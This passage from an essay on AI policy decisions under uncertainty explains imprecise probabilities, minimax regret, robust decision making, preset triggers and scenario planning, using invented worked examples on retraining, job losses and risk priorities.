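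The calculation also doesn't protect against an error that all the economists share. If all their probabilities are twice as high as they should be, the median should be 5% rather than 10%, and even the measure that averts 20 only breaks even.

For extinction, the disagreement between forecasts usually changes the decision. Suppose a measure would avert a loss 100 times its cost if AI would otherwise cause extinction. The measure is then worthwhile if the probability of extinction is above 1%. At least three-quarters of the tournament's superforecasters gave 1% or less, while the median domain expert gave 3%. If the loss includes everyone who might ever be born, the threshold falls so low that almost any measure passes, so it can't help anyone choose. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe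 in God.

### Ranges, regret and robust plans

When nobody trusts a single probability, the government can use a range, called an *imprecise probability*. In an invented example, a country would lose 30 if AI progress is rapid and it has done nothing to prepare. A small programme costs 1 and averts 20 of that loss. A large one costs 6 and averts all of it.

| | Loss if progress isn't rapid | Loss if progress is rapid | Average loss at a 2% chance of rapid progress | Average loss at a 20% chance |
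|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 30 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Small programme | 1 | 11 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Large programme | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the government believes only that the chance is between 2% and 20%, it can already reject the large programme, because the small one does better at every probability in that range. The large programme makes sense only above 50%. The range doesn't settle the choice between doing nothing and the small programme, which depends on whether the chance is above 5%.

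*Minimax regret* means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, which requires no probabilities. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been. If progress is rapid, the best choice is the large programme, with a loss of 6, so doing nothing has a regret of 24 and the small programme a regret of 5. If progress isn't rapid, the best choice is to do nothing, so the small programme has a regret of 1 and the large one a regret of 6. The maximum regret is therefore 24 for doing nothing, 6 for the large programme and 5 for the small one, so the small programme is the best choice under this rule.

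This rule is less cautious than always preparing for the worst case, which would favour the large programme. But adding an option that nobody would choose can change which programme it selects. Suppose an adviser suggests a state fund that buys shares in AI companies, with a loss of 12 if progress isn't rapid and 3 if it is. The fund's maximum regret is 12, so the rule rejects it. But the best result under rapid progress is now a loss of 3 instead of 6, which raises the small programme's maximum regret to 8. The large programme's is still 6, so the rule now selects the large programme. The rule would also give the same results if rapid progress had a one-in-a-million chance, so it is best used only when nobody can give even a rough range for the probability.

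Researchers at RAND developed *robust decision making* to find the conditions under which a plan fails. Planners test the plan against many combinations of assumptions, identify what the failures have in common, and change the plan to deal with them.

Suppose a retraining programme can find new work for 2% of a country's workers each year. The planners count it as a failure if more than 5% of workers are still waiting for a new job at the end of the period.

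| Workers who lose their jobs to AI | Still waiting if the losses take 2 years | If they take 5 years | If they take 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 16% | 10% | 0% |

The programme fails in three of the nine cases, and the speed of job losses matters more than the total. It can cope with 20% of workers losing their jobs over ten years, but not with 10% losing them over two. If the planners double its capacity, it fails only when 20% lose their jobs within two years. For that case they could add income payments, which don't depend on finding anyone a job.

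A plan that fails in three of nine cases doesn't necessarily have a one-in-three chance of failing, because nobody has said how likely each case is. The method can test only the assumptions that planners think of. But it gives people who disagree about the future something specific to discuss, such as whether AI could displace a tenth of workers within two years.

Support for retraining among real economists fits this pattern. Karger and colleagues' respondents expected retraining to raise growth by 0.1 percentage points in 2030, and by 0.2 points if AI progressed rapidly, so it looks helpful either way. But some doubted that workers could retrain as fast as AI would take over their tasks.

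### Plans with preset triggers

A government can also put off an expensive decision and specify in advance what evidence would lead it to act. It has to act early enough for the response to work. If an indicator doubles at a steady rate, the right trigger is

trigger = level at which the response must be ready / 2^(time to prepare / doubling time)

Suppose the government needs the larger retraining programme by the time 4% of workers are waiting for new jobs. Expanding it takes 18 months, and the number waiting doubles every six months, so the trigger should be 4% / 2³, or 0.5%. An ordinary recession could easily set off a trigger that low. Preparing some of the response in advance, for example by passing the law, would allow a higher trigger and fewer false alarms.

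Sarma and colleagues suggest a different trigger for each type of policy. Security measures should depend on what AI systems can do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts are. Help for workers can wait until jobs are lost or wages fall, but governments need to build benefit systems and training capacity years earlier.

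They also propose two signs that forecasts that AGI is far off need revision: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks by themselves, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both look much closer than when the RAND review appeared in early 2026. That October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, although this is not the same as automating 46% of research. AI companies hold the best data on this and may not want to share them. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest common standards for measuring how much of the work AI does, through voluntary commitments or agreements that governments arrange.

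But they advise against making triggers automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy much. They explain that thresholds are hard to define in advance, that people dispute what it means when AI crosses one, and that the right response depends on circumstances.

A recent episode supports their caution. In January 2026, more than a million AI agents appeared to be running their own social network, Moltbook. Security researchers then found that people had directed much of the activity. A law that shut down AI services as soon as agents began organising themselves might have taken effect needlessly.

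The lack of response to earlier milestones could also be an argument for automatic triggers, since governments may keep finding reasons to wait. It makes sense to automate responses that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as longer unemployment benefits when joblessness rises. For expensive or restrictive measures, the trigger could instead require a public review by a fixed date.

### Scenarios without priorities

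In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts mainly as tools for building scenarios. They want governments to look for AI futures that are plausible, would have serious consequences and have not been adequately prepared for. Governments would ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of when AGI will arrive. Military planners take this approach when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

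They found that forecasts of AGI's arrival have moved earlier across expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They rate the direction of that shift, and trends in computing power and investment, as robust signals. They give their lowest rating to specific dates and to forecasts of AI's economic impact, partly because there is no agreed way to predict how quickly people will adopt AI.

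The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks. The ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not their accuracy, and even their independence is doubtful because everyone is reacting to the same AI progress. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Their review may have a similar weakness because language models drafted most of its text. The researchers checked the facts and citations and saw no consistent bias, but they accept that the models might share blind spots.

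The main objection to scenario planning is that it doesn't set priorities. A planner can always think of another plausible disaster, and no government can prepare for all of them. Sarma and colleagues discuss the common argument that preparing too little for AGI would be worse than preparing too much. They concede that, taken to extremes, this argument can justify almost any amount of spending, and that money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones.

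They recommend starting with investments that would be useful in every scenario, such as technical experts in government, independent tests of AI models and channels for international cooperation. This is sensible for inexpensive investments, but it doesn't show how to choose between two expensive programmes that are useful in different scenarios.

Calling a scenario "plausible" is also a judgement about its probability. Sarma and colleagues mostly assume that AI progress will continue. They call a long stagnation plausible too, but don't develop that scenario in detail. That is reasonable for a review of AGI forecasting, but it means that they too had to prioritise some plausible futures over others.

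Rough probabilities would make such choices explicit. Suppose a government has 8 to spend and is considering four programmes that cost 4 each. The figures are invented.

| Preparing for | Loss averted if it happens | Probability | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI-assisted cyberattacks | 30 | 40–70% | 12–21 |
| Sudden job losses | 50 | 5–20% | 2.5–10 |
| Loss of control of an AI system | 1,000 | 0.1–5% | 1–50 |
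| A collapse in AI investment | 20 | 5–10% | 1–2 |

All four scenarios are plausible and serious. The government can spend 4 on cyberdefence, which is worth the cost at every probability in the range, and nothing on preparing for an investment collapse, which isn't worth the cost at any of them. It can afford to prepare for at most one of the other two scenarios, and better forecasts could change which one it should choose.

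Even then, people who accept the same forecasts may choose differently because they want different things. Karger and colleagues asked economists and the public about guaranteeing a government-funded job to any adult who wants one. Only 14% of the economists supported it, compared with 57% of the public, although the economists expected it to raise labour force participation more than any of the other five policies in the survey.
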